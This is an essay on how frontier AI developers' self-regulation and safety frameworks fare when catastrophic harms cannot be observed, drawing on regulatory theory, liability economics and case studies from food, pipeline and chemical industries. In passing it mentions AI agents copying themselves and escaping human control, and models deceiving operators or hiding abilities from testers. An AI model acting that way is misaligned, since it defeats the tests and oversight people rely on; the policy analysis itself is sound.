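# Self-regulation of frontier AI when catastrophic outcomes cannot be observed

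## What it means for a catastrophic outcome to be unobservable, and why that matters for self-regulation

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under self-regulation, they write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or through an industry body, without a law requiring them to. The gravest harms these rules address are catastrophic outcomes, meaning mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. No AI system has yet caused either, so developers and governments have to write safety rules without any examples to work from.

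Research on regulation offers two pieces of advice that bear on harms that cannot be observed. The first is that a government that cannot measure a harm should regulate how firms manage their risks instead of the results they achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) developed this idea from American rules on food, chemicals and pollution. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies it to AI and argues that it may often be the only practical choice for "ill-defined, hard-to-specify, or even hidden harms". The second is that industries regulate themselves well mainly where somebody can see the results. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, comes close to this when it lists clear and impartial evaluation of compliance among the things a successful programme seems to need. However, an auditor may confirm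 that a firm follows a rule without learning whether the rule prevents any harm. Together, the two pieces of advice seem to make hidden harm a reason both to rely on a firm's own risk management and to distrust it.

### Three kinds of regulation, and self-regulation

Part of the conflict comes from vocabulary. Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. The stages are planning, acting, and producing results, which include side effects on the public.

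Technology-based regulation applies to the acting stage. It prescribes equipment or steps, as when a building code requires a smoke detector in every bedroom. Performance-based regulation applies to results. For example, a car must stop within a set distance in a braking test, and the manufacturer may use any brakes that achieve this. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires a firm to analyse its risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, carry out the plan.

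The last of these is the least familiar, but it applies to much of what people eat. Under a rule that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing and find the points at which it can control them. For each point, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it. It also writes down what it will do when a check fails and keeps records for inspectors. The department sets none of these limits, but its inspectors can fault a plan that doesn't meet its general requirements. The definition includes "usually" because some laws require only a plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less of them, but doesn't require them to carry it out.

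No law requires self-regulation. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) defines the industry-wide form as an association of firms that voluntarily control their collective behaviour, often in the hope of avoiding costlier government rules. A single firm can also regulate itself through its own policy. For instance, many firms adopted guidelines for good environmental management published by European regulators, although no law obliged them to. As with management-based regulation, the firm chooses its own limits and methods, and the paperwork can look identical. But a firm that breaks its own rules faces a penalty under management-based regulation, whereas under self-regulation it may face embarrassment or pressure from other members of its association.

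Writers on regulation have blurred the line between self-regulation and government regulation with the names they use. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed that the government compel each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak, an independent group inside the company would do most of the policing, and the law would punish violations. The head of that group would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled the group, and failing to do so would be a crime. Companies would do much of the regulating under this scheme, but the state would also have a large role. Coglianese and Lazer note that "enforced self-regulation", like the "mandated self-regulation" of other scholars, resembles what they call management-based regulation. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication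 in Practice*, adds the label "regulation of self-regulation".

One author may therefore recommend self-regulation for hidden harms while another warns against it, because they have different arrangements in mind. Distinguishing the arrangements resolves only some of the conflict. Coglianese and Lazer concede that where a government cannot set standards for results or technology, it may also struggle to define good management.

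### Four ways for an outcome to stay hidden

For regulation, an outcome is observable when a particular party can see it in time to act on it. An outcome can be unobservable in at least four ways.

Some outcomes are too rare to measure by counting them at a single company. No laboratory test can show that a chemical plant handles its chemicals safely, and a serious accident is unlikely at any one plant in any one year. But the American worker-safety rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, so a regulator can add up accidents across all of them. Frontier AI has no comparable pool, because, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out, only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any one time. One harm the paper considers is an AI model instructing someone in how to acquire a biological weapon. A few years without an attack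 using such a weapon would be little evidence of whether the yearly chance was one in fifty or one in five thousand.

Evidence of other outcomes arrives too late to inform the decision. Laboratories can find bacteria in meat, but the results take days and the meat spoils, so plants sometimes ship it before the results come back. For AI the delay could be years. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, can use them long afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) identifies the difficulty of stopping capabilities from spreading as one of the basic problems of governing these models. By the time a stolen model did serious damage, its maker might have trained several successors and protected them with the same weak security.

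It can also be impossible to trace an outcome to one firm. Around 2000, American health authorities estimated that food poisoning caused about 76 million illnesses and 5,000 deaths a year. But sick people can seldom tell which plant the bacteria came from, and Coglianese and Lazer argue that plants therefore have too little reason to invest in safety. According to Schuett and colleagues, criminals already use AI systems to find software flaws and write convincing phishing messages. If an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals across a country, everyone would see the harm, but investigators might never establish whose model had helped, or whether the attackers had used more than one.

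The remaining possibility is an outcome so severe that nobody learns from it afterwards. Safety rules commonly follow disasters. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to look for new ways of preventing chemical accidents. Congress ordered a new set of rules in 1990, and the worker-safety agency adopted them in 1992. That correction depended on Congress and the agency still being able to act. Schuett and colleagues list the danger that autonomous AI agents might copy themselves, acquire resources and eventually escape human control. If the loss of control were permanent, people would no longer be able to apply the lesson. None of Coglianese and Lazer's three cases resembles this.

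One event could combine several of these features. An engineered pandemic might be rare and untraceable, and might come years after the model that made it possible. The distinctions still matter because they affect how far experience from other industries applies to AI. In the food case, contamination was hidden at individual plants but visible in the national totals. American health authorities recorded a 23 per cent fall in the combined incidence of seven foodborne infections between 1996 and 2001, as the new rules came in. That figure is only suggestive, since other things changed too. But it gave the government some way to judge whether planning requirements worked, whereas there is no such national total for AI catastrophes.

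### Observable by whom?

A firm can often see what its regulator cannot. Braithwaite found examples in interviews with many government officials and more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug maker, the government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date beforehand. The parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. Another company's quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff were marking weak samples as full strength, so he slipped understrength product into the samples to see who would catch it. A government inspector had no legal power to do that. One executive told Braithwaite that his firm instructed its officers to answer government inspectors' questions but volunteer nothing.

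Frontier AI has a similar imbalance. A developer has the records of a training run, the results of its internal tests and the logs of how customers use its models. A regulator has whatever the developer chooses, or is legally required, to report. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and Anderljung and colleagues want registration and reporting requirements for this reason. Rival developers can study one another's released models but not the unreleased ones, and the public is likely to see little besides the damage.

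A firm may see a danger and still not act on it. Braithwaite calls this the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation, because companies may be more able than governments to police their own conduct but no more willing. Coglianese and Lazer add that when rules rely on a firm's own analysis, the hazards only an expert insider would notice are often the ones the insider can most easily leave out of the plan.

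Braithwaite's quality manager could measure the strength of a drug batch at any time, but an AI developer cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened. It can measure only proxies, such as test scores and records of smaller incidents. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly, and Schuett and colleagues worry that future systems may deceive even their operators, which would make safety tests hard to trust. Regulators therefore lack some information that the firm could disclose and some that nobody has, which a disclosure law cannot produce.

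### Safety frameworks

Developers organise much of this work through a safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer usually picks a capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests new models and promises stronger safeguards, or a delay, for any that cross the threshold. Schuett and colleagues discuss the practice under the name "responsible capability scaling", alongside related measures such as securing model weights and monitoring misuse. Developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A framework that rests only on a company's promise is self-regulation in the strict sense, since the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and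 decides what the results mean. But the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to a European office, so the same practice may be voluntary in one place and compulsory in another.

People who accept this disagree about what unobservable outcomes imply for self-regulation. Some think they are a reason to leave risk management to the developers, because nobody else knows enough to do it. Others think they make self-regulation fail, because a firm has little reason to pay for safety that no one can check. A third group wants developers to use risk processes that outsiders can inspect, so that scrutiny of how a developer works makes up for the missing evidence about results.

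## The view that hidden outcomes favour leaving risk management to developers

People who want to leave risk management to frontier developers usually argue that a government knows too little to write detailed rules for them. Coglianese and Lazer made a careful version of this argument in 2003 for older industries.

### Choosing a kind of regulation by its cost

*Management-Based Regulation* assumes that a government has already chosen a goal and wants to reach it at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on research, monitoring and enforcement. If the government's share were zero, any kind of regulation would work equally well. Officials could write a perfect equipment rule for each factory and revise it whenever technology improved, put exactly the right tax on every unit of harm, or judge every firm's safety plan correctly. In practice,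 governments pay for all of this work, and some of it is much cheaper in one industry than in another.

Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a firm can usually work out how to reduce a harm more easily than a government can. A meat packer, for example, knows where its production line tends to go wrong. But that knowledge isn't enough to justify deferring to the packer, who may have no reason to spend money on the problem or tell anyone about it. The important question is whether the government can use the firm's knowledge to benefit the public.

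They then compare industries on two features. One is how much it costs the government to measure results, which is low when officials can observe the harm itself or something that tracks it closely. For example, an agency can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector on the chimney. Where measurement is cheap, performance-based regulation works well because each firm can look for the least expensive way to meet the target.

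The other feature is how alike the firms are. An industry counts as homogeneous only if most firms operate in similar ways today and their technology is also fairly stable over time. When both conditions hold, one prescribed method will suit nearly everyone for years, so the government can afford to find out what that method is. Combining the two features gives four cases:

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ, or technology changes quickly |
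|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based regulation | Performance-based regulation |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Technology-based regulation | Management-based regulation |

Regulation is hardest when firms differ widely and their outcomes can't be observed. Nobody can check whether firms are meeting a performance target, and a rule about equipment will fit some firms badly and soon go out of date. If the government knows in general terms what it wants, it can still require firms to plan for that goal. Coglianese and Lazer find a "strong theoretical justification" for this management-based regulation in such cases, other things being equal. The more firms differ, the more each knows that the regulator doesn't, and the more the public could gain from letting firms choose their own methods. They describe these gains as potential, since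 a firm may still write a plan that suits itself.

Frontier AI seems to belong in this cell, since its worst harms are hidden and developers keep replacing their models with new ones.

### Rare and severe accidents

Food poisoning is hard to trace but happens every day, so it is a doubtful guide to disasters. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) covers industries with rarer and worse accidents, comparing the rules for pipelines and for offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering.

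The committee found the usual labels unhelpful. People often called rules that require a safety management system "performance-based", although these rules don't require firms to achieve any particular result. The committee therefore sorted rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a risk (micro) or the risk as a whole (macro).

Pipeline regulation includes an example of each type. American and Canadian regulators require operators to run a low electric current through steel pipe to prevent corrosion. This is a micro-means rule, and it makes sense because engineers understand corrosion well and the remedy works almost everywhere. A micro-ends rule gives a formula for the highest safe pressure in a pipe and lets the designer choose the steel and the wall thickness. A macro-means rule requires operators to write and run a programme to prevent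 damage by people digging or ploughing nearby, and the right precautions depend on who lives and works along the route. Liability law is the macro-ends example, because it makes an operator pay when a pipeline causes harm, whatever went wrong. Management-based regulation is another name for the macro-means type.

According to the committee, catastrophic risks often come from several conditions interacting at a particular site. An offshore platform can explode or capsize because of a combination of events that no rule about a single valve would address, and the regulator is unlikely to know the combination in advance. Britain and the United States therefore keep detailed rules for familiar offshore hazards and also require each operator to find and manage any others.

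The National Academies committee acknowledges that these rules rest on a presumption that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". Incident data seldom settles the matter. In one of the committee's examples, a platform operator reduces ordinary injuries during drilling and maintenance without much affecting the risk of an explosion. Another example is a multinational drilling company based in Britain, where the law required a safety management system years before the United States did. An American official would struggle to tell whether the US rule had changed anything the company did. Near misses might help regulators follow trends, but the committee doubts that they track major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable limits.

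The committee points out that any kind of rule against infrequent events would be hard to evaluate, so a lack of proof that management-based rules work is a weak reason to prefer a different instrument. But it isn't evidence that they prevent catastrophes either. The committee also complains that claims about the merits of each type of rule are too often anecdotal.

Flexible rules did not let governments do less, either. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, which was manageable because they could work quickly through a checklist. When it began requiring management systems, it had to rethink what sort of inspectors it needed, and it told operators to hire independent auditors. Britain and Norway, the best-developed examples of leaving the method to the firm, had relatively large regulatory staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. British officials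 spent days on a platform talking to workers and managers.

### Leashes and private certifiers

Coglianese and Crum apply the argument to AI by contrasting guardrails with leashes. A guardrail is a fixed rule about how developers must design a system or how it must perform, whereas a leash is a duty on the firm to keep monitoring and controlling the system. They think guardrails suit AI badly because AI systems vary so much in their design, training data and uses. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, won't prevent discrimination if a model can infer race from postcodes. An AI-assisted brake can be tested like any other brake, but there is no equivalent test for a chatbot that people use for research, programming and drafting letters.

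Their proposal leaves each firm to write its own procedures for finding and reducing risks, and to choose most of its safeguards. A firm would have to consider promising techniques, such as building human experts' judgement into training, and explain its decision, but it wouldn't have to adopt them. The law would require the firm to have a risk management system and to document what its AI is for and how it might fail. It could also require adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as well as outside audits and regulator access to records and training information. If a system was especially risky or had caused trouble before, the regulator might insist on approving the firm's plan. A few fixed rules could remain, such as requiring chatbots to refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line.

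Under this approach, a firm could decide how to manage its risks but not whether to do so. Coglianese and Crum expect some firms to "go through the motions" unless regulators keep checking. They leave open how detailed the requirements should be and whether test results should go to the public or only to regulators.

Coglianese and Crum have less to say about catastrophe. Their three main examples are a fatal collision, social media posts about suicide and biased classification software, all of which did visible damage. The collision happened in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but couldn't identify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, since any reviewer knows that drivers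 hit pedestrians in the dark, but a reviewer looking for an unprecedented disaster has no such experience to draw on. At most, their approach of requiring firms to search for hidden harms would uncover some that the firms would otherwise have missed.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes that private bodies certify frontier developers that choose to apply. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies. Developers that joined would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when their customers misused their models.

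Ball's proposal is less strict than the leash in that developers could stay out, though they would then remain exposed to lawsuits. It is stricter in that developers who joined would have to satisfy a body outside the company. The law would set up and supervise the certifiers and grant the protection from lawsuits. This isn't self-regulation in the strict sense, because the certifiers would need the government's permission to operate.

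In the National Academies' terms, Ball would give up part of a macro-ends rule. The worst harms offer some reason to do this, because the threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent them. The National Academies committee notes that a disaster can cause greater losses than a firm can pay for, and that managers may discount an accident they expect to happen after they have left. If liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophe, the public loses less by giving some of it up. But developers also gain less, because protection from a lawsuit that would bankrupt a company anyway isn't worth much to it. They would probably join to avoid claims over smaller and more frequent kinds of misuse. Whether certification also reduced the risk of catastrophe would depend on what the certifiers required, and they would have no more past cases to learn from than anyone else.

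### What the regulator doesn't know either

One objection is that developers don't understand the dangers themselves. Supporters of the view can agree, and reply that the regulator doesn't either.

Suppose a model gives a user partial help with growing a dangerous virus, and somebody must decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Neither the developer nor an official knows how often such help would lead to an attack. But the developer knows what data the model learned from, how easily testers can talk it out of a refusal, and roughly how many legitimate biologists a stricter filter would obstruct. Giving the decision to the official would not reduce the uncertainty they share, and would put someone in charge who knows less about everything else. A mistake in a rule would also affect every developer, whereas developers who make their own decisions will at least make different mistakes.

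Coglianese and Crum make part of this case when they write that regulators can know less than the firms they oversee, and that AI is developing in more directions than even a well-informed agency could map. The further claim that regulators and firms are *equally* ignorant of untried dangers isn't always true. A government may have secret intelligence about who is trying to obtain biological weapons. It can also collect reports from several developers and notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

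Even where developers and officials are equally unsure about a danger, the argument does not account for their incentives. They may still choose differently, because the developer would lose sales from a delay, while most victims of a catastrophe would be other people. Strong evidence limits how far such interests can sway a decision, but here the evidence is weak.

Hidden outcomes also undermine one of the usual benefits of flexibility. *Management-Based Regulation* describes how firms that choose their own methods can experiment and find better ones. A food company that tries a new way of cleaning its equipment can test for bacteria afterwards. An AI developer that replaces an expensive safeguard with a cheap one may go years without a catastrophe either way, so it won't know whether the cheap one works as well. Such experiments can still show which safeguards are cheaper or less annoying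 to customers, but they are much less likely to show which ones prevent disasters.

### Whether frontier developers differ enough

The industries that Coglianese and Lazer studied were large and varied, whereas frontier AI has only a few developers, who train large neural networks by broadly similar methods. If these developers are similar enough, they may belong in the bottom left-hand cell of the table, where the government can prescribe particular tests and safeguards. It also costs a government less to learn about a few companies. An agency that could never study every chemical site in depth might be able to study half a dozen AI developers that way.

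Coglianese and Crum don't fully answer this. Much of the variety they describe is across AI as a whole, from film recommendations to cancer screening, and we learn little from it about how frontier developers differ from one another. Their remarks about general-purpose models are more relevant, since one model can have thousands of uses and each may carry its own risks, but all frontier developers share this problem.

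The better reply is that AI changes quickly. By Coglianese and Lazer's definition, an industry whose technology changes quickly isn't homogeneous, even if all its firms look the same at a given time. A rule written for chatbots that only answer questions may not suit agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, and governments can take a long time to change a rule. The National Academies committee warns that where technology changes fast, prescriptive rules may become outdated or hinder better methods. It gives the example of a 2016 American rule on cementing offshore wells, which required operators to keep the pipe properly centred but let them choose the device, because the regulator expected new ones to appear.

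Another argument for flexible rules comes from pipeline regulation. Large pipeline operators tended to like rules that let them choose the method, while many small gas companies found such rules impractical and asked for plain instructions. Frontier developers are more like the large operators, since they can afford risk specialists.

The reply about time works better for some precautions than for others. It is convincing for safeguards built into a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, because these have to change as models do. It is weaker for rules such as requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, or requiring serious incidents to be reported within a few days, because these would suit every developer and might last for years. Pipeline regulators prescribe the electric current that stops corrosion but let operators design their own programmes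 to prevent damage from digging. Frontier AI could have a similar mixture, which would leave developers in charge of much of their risk management but not all of it.

### From flexible rules to no rules

This reasoning has a bigger gap when people use it to defend voluntary safety frameworks. Coglianese and Lazer compare three kinds of government regulation, and they write that choosing among them "presumes that there is a need for government regulation in the first place". Their table helps an official decide what sort of rule to write but doesn't include the option of writing none, so a developer can't cite it as a reason for the government to stay away.

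One reply is that some firms manage risks without compulsion. Coglianese and Lazer include such a case in their model of how penalties affect firms, and mention that a food company "known to make people ill will not stay in business very long". An AI developer might have an equally strong interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that claim about motives needs its own evidence. The food company's incentive also fails when customers can't trace their illness to it. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most commonly need pressure both to write a good plan and to carry it out. They add that a firm may adopt a voluntary programme mainly for the publicity.

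Another reply is that a management-based rule works badly if the agency in charge can't tell a good plan from a poor one, and few governments have had long to build expertise in frontier AI. Voluntary frameworks give developers a chance to work out which tests and safeguards are practical, and lawmakers can borrow from them later. Similarly, pipeline and offshore regulators in all four countries that the National Academies committee studied refer in their rules to standards that industry bodies helped write. This is a reasonable case for relying on voluntary frameworks while an agency hires and trains its staff, but it weakens as the agency becomes able to enforce its own rules.

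## The view that hidden outcomes defeat self-regulation

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of evidence. They think a company with rivals will spend too little on precautions whose effect no outsider can see. People often state this view as a rule of thumb that self-regulation works only where outsiders can see how firms perform. The writers who studied self-regulation in older industries made narrower claims.

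### Where the rule comes from

Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, argue that self-regulation can be an effective and efficient form of social control "at least in some contexts", and complain that economists have largely ignored it. Because the article is a qualified defence of self-regulation, it is a poor source to cite for a general rule against it.

An Australian government taskforce took evidence from businesses, consumer groups and public agencies in 1999 and 2000 on where self-regulation works best. In the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, it concluded that self-regulation is likely to be most effective for clearly defined problems with "no high risk of serious or widespread harm to consumers". None of its ten conclusions requires outsiders to see results. The taskforce was worried about what would happen if self-regulation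 failed, and it drew on a government checklist that recommended self-regulation for unlikely problems with small consequences.

This is in some ways a stronger objection to voluntary safety frameworks than the rule of thumb, because it applies whether or not anyone can see the harm. Everybody can see a plane crash, but by the taskforce's standard crashes are too serious to leave to the airlines' own rules. Better measurement of AI risk therefore wouldn't answer the objection. However, the taskforce didn't rule out self-regulation for any whole class of problem. It decided that officials should judge each case separately, since a well-designed scheme can sometimes work even in an unpromising industry.

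Some of its other conditions suit frontier AI better. The Australian securities regulator told the taskforce that a scheme can more easily cover an industry made up of a few large firms. But the taskforce also preferred mature industries, in which rogue traders have gone out of business, and frontier AI is very young.

The taskforce's consultants came closer to the rule of thumb. Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances* examined codes of conduct in industries such as advertising, accounting and general insurance. In every one, some parties knew things that others didn't. The consultants concluded that self-regulation becomes harder as the problem grows more complex and the gap in knowledge widens, but not that it fails wherever such a gap exists.

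One of their cases was an especially easy problem. When Australian supermarkets introduced barcode scanners, customers worried that the till would charge more than the shelf price. Overcharging was already illegal, but hardly anyone would go to court over such small sums. The supermarkets adopted an "item free" policy, so a shopper who caught a wrong price didn't pay for the item. The consultants thought this gave shops a much better incentive to charge correctly than the threat of legal action. It worked because any shopper could compare a receipt with a shelf label.

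AI developers have no equivalent of the receipt. The consultants list the main ways an industry learns about the harm it does: complaints, the views of consumer and community groups, satisfaction surveys and earlier government studies. These mostly record what has already happened to people, so they would give a developer little warning of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Lenox makes visibility central, but he almost reverses the rule of thumb. He argues that when outsiders can see each firm's record, firms have a reason to improve individually and don't need a joint scheme. Industries set up joint schemes because outsiders can't see who is careful and therefore blame everyone. He thinks such schemes can work if they check on their members and expel those that break the rules. Among four trade association programmes he discusses, those that avoided attracting the worst polluters had a history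 of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox suspects that expulsion explains the difference, though he calls this speculation. He requires that somebody can see whether members follow the rules, which is less demanding than requiring the public to see whether the rules prevent harm.

So the rule of thumb has less authority than its wide use suggests. The case for it depends on how good the reasons for it are, and there are at least three.

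### Rewarding a firm nobody can identify

Lenox argues that a firm that pays for precautions has higher costs than rivals that skip them, and the rivals can cut their prices until the careful firm earns nothing extra from its precautions. If its managers persist out of altruism, he expects shareholders to remove them or competitors to drive the firm out of business. Precautions therefore last only if somebody outside the firm makes them worth paying for. For example, customers might pay more for a safer product, or activists might organise a boycott of a careless firm.

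How well outsiders do this depends on whether they can assess a firm's performance and whether they can tell competitors apart. Lenox combines the two in a table, here with his own labels for how outsiders would behave:

| | Outsiders can't assess a firm's performance | Outsiders can assess a firm's performance |
|---|---|---|
| **They can tell competitors apart** | Simplistic but targeted | Informed and precise |
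| **They can't tell competitors apart** | Arbitrary and capricious | Ambivalent (or worse) |

Outsiders who are "informed and precise" penalise polluters and reward cleaner firms, which gives each firm its own reason to improve. Those who are "arbitrary and capricious" may attack a firm because it is large and well known, even if it is more careful than its competitors. "Ambivalent (or worse)" describes the case where one firm publishes detailed figures about itself and its rivals publish nothing. Outsiders then have nothing to compare the figures with and may ignore them, or activists may use them against the only firm that was open. Lenox doesn't explain "simplistic but targeted", but it presumably describes people who know that firms differ and judge them by a crude sign, such as whether they belong to a scheme.

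Where frontier AI belongs in this table depends on which quality of a model people care about. Customers can quickly compare the speed, price and usefulness of two models, and they switch when one gets better. Nobody can compare the chance that each model will help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. A developer that tries to be open about this risk could also have the experience Lenox describes. If it announces that its model gave testers some help with a dangerous virus, it may get alarming headlines, while a rival that never ran the test gets none.

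Using a model for longer doesn't help customers judge its catastrophic risk either. Tasman Asia Pacific describes "experience" goods, whose quality people can judge only after buying and using them. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has learned a lot about how well it writes, but almost nothing about how close it came to enabling a disaster. According to the Tuck School of Business, people resist paying more for quality they can't verify, and poor products then flood the market. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't charge extra for reducing catastrophic risk, even if customers wanted to pay for it.

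Investors face a similar problem. Suppose a developer holds back a model for six weeks of extra testing. Its revenue that quarter is lower, and if no disaster follows, investors can't tell whether the delay prevented one. Rival developers understand the technology better than investors do, but they can't shame a careless company or exclude it from a joint scheme unless they can see its internal practices. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, let members monitor themselves and tended to attract the dirtier firms.

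### Effort goes where people measure it

Even a company that sincerely wants to prevent catastrophe has to divide its staff and money between that and its other work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

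A simple version of the model shows why. A worker spends *a* hours on a task the employer can measure and *b* hours on one the employer can't. She earns a bonus of *r* for each hour of measured work and nothing for the other kind. How tired she gets depends only on her total hours, *a + b*, so moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns her *r* more without tiring her more. She therefore keeps moving hours until *b* is zero, however small the bonus. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat salary, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employers pay a fixed salary even when part of the work is easy to count.

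A frontier developer is in the worker's position. Customers and investors pay it for more capable models but not for avoiding a catastrophe. Its managers can correct for this inside the company by putting tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs, as Holmström and Milgrom suggest. For example, they could employ safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on launching models. But no one can pay the whole company a flat salary, and the managers who set the safety team's budget and decide whether to follow its advice still answer to customers and investors who reward launches.

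The same thing could happen within safety work. Journalists and users quickly find a chatbot that insults people or gives dangerous medical advice, so a developer has good reason to fix these faults. It has less reason to find out whether a model could hide its abilities from testers, because few outsiders would notice if it never checked. A developer could therefore improve every year on the safety measures that outsiders see while neglecting the dangers that matter most. This is a prediction from the theory, and testing it would require detailed records of how developers spend their money.

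The prediction also depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort, and sometimes they don't. A developer that protects its model weights from theft protects its most valuable trade secret as well as the public. Engineers who learn to stop a model from explaining how to make a simple poison may reuse much of that work to stop it from helping with worse weapons. When a precaution also serves a firm's commercial interests, the firm may take it without any outside reward for preventing catastrophe.

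### Damages that a firm can't pay

Lawsuits don't require anyone to identify the careful firm beforehand, since they work after the harm has occurred. But they may not solve the problem, because a disaster can cost more than a firm can pay, as the National Academies committee noted. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for people who can't pay the damages a court awards against them.

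Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best choice of *x* for society minimises *x + p(x) × h*. A firm that must pay for all the harm has the same goal. But if its assets *y* are worth less than *h*, the most it can lose is *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x) × y* instead and takes only as much care as would suit an accident that does harm *y*.

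A developer's own loss from a catastrophe can be far smaller than society's. If a developer is worth $500 billion, a precaution that cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves it at most $500 million on average. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the same precaution saves society $10 billion on average. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore skip the precaution if it costs between $500 million and $10 billion, even though taking it would benefit society.

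The $500 million is a maximum, because the firm loses everything only if a court holds it responsible. If investigators had a 50% chance of tracing the harm to the firm's model, the precaution would be worth only $250 million to it. Smaller developers would have even less reason to pay for the precaution, since one worth $20 billion would gain at most $20 million from it, although its model might be just as dangerous.

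Shavell found that the problem is milder when firms are liable only if they were negligent, since a firm that takes the care a court would require then owes nothing. Suppose a firm would lose $500 billion if held liable for a catastrophe, and an $800 million precaution would reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If the firm is liable however careful it was, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $500 million, so the firm doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, the precaution removes the firm's entire expected loss of $1.5 billion, so the firm takes it. But this works only if a court could determine afterwards that a reasonable developer would have taken the precaution. Judges usually decide such questions by looking at what the industry knew and did, and the industry's past practice would offer little guidance on an unprecedented catastrophe.

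Consultants for the Australian Treasury's taskforce noted a 1983 argument that self-regulation by nuclear plant operators would succeed only if an accident threatened them with large financial losses. For a catastrophe, the largest loss the law can impose on a firm is the whole firm, unless the law requires the firm to carry insurance and an insurer is willing to sell it.

### When commitments change conduct

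These arguments are all based on incentives, and they suggest that a company's promises will mean little when nobody can check them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested when such promises lead to real changes. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Some of the sites had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the government, and they studied which of those sites then improved.

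Sites were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when the sites had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites that had often broken the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own sense of what it ought to do but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

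Their companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined pollution. On average, sites that committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic substances, and regulators scrutinized them less afterwards. Short and Toffel found strong evidence of both effects among sites with good compliance records, but none among sites with bad ones. Since sites chose whether to make the commitment, some of the improvement may reflect the kind of site that volunteers rather than the commitment itself.

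The finding about close surveillance supports people who distrust unobserved self-regulation, but the finding about threats is harder for them to explain. If firms acted only on the incentives that outsiders provide, an explicit threat should have made them more likely to keep their word. It seems that some managers follow through partly because they think they should, and that threats can weaken this motive. The mechanisms described by Lenox and by Holmström and Milgrom do not include this motive.

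It would be risky to assume that frontier developers resemble the good sites. The researchers could separate reliable companies from unreliable ones because inspectors had years of compliance records, and no comparable record exists for AI safety. The law also already limited the sites' pollution, and inspectors could enforce it whether or not a site had made a commitment. A developer's framework has that kind of legal support only where a law requires it.

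### How much large firms have to lose

One reply to Shavell is that a developer with $500 billion to lose still has a strong reason to be careful. In the worked example, it should be willing to pay up to $500 million to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Many sensible precautions cost far less, such as requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, or a few weeks of testing by an outside team. A firm that understands its own interests will take these precautions without being forced to, so the limit on liability doesn't imply that large developers will be careless in general.

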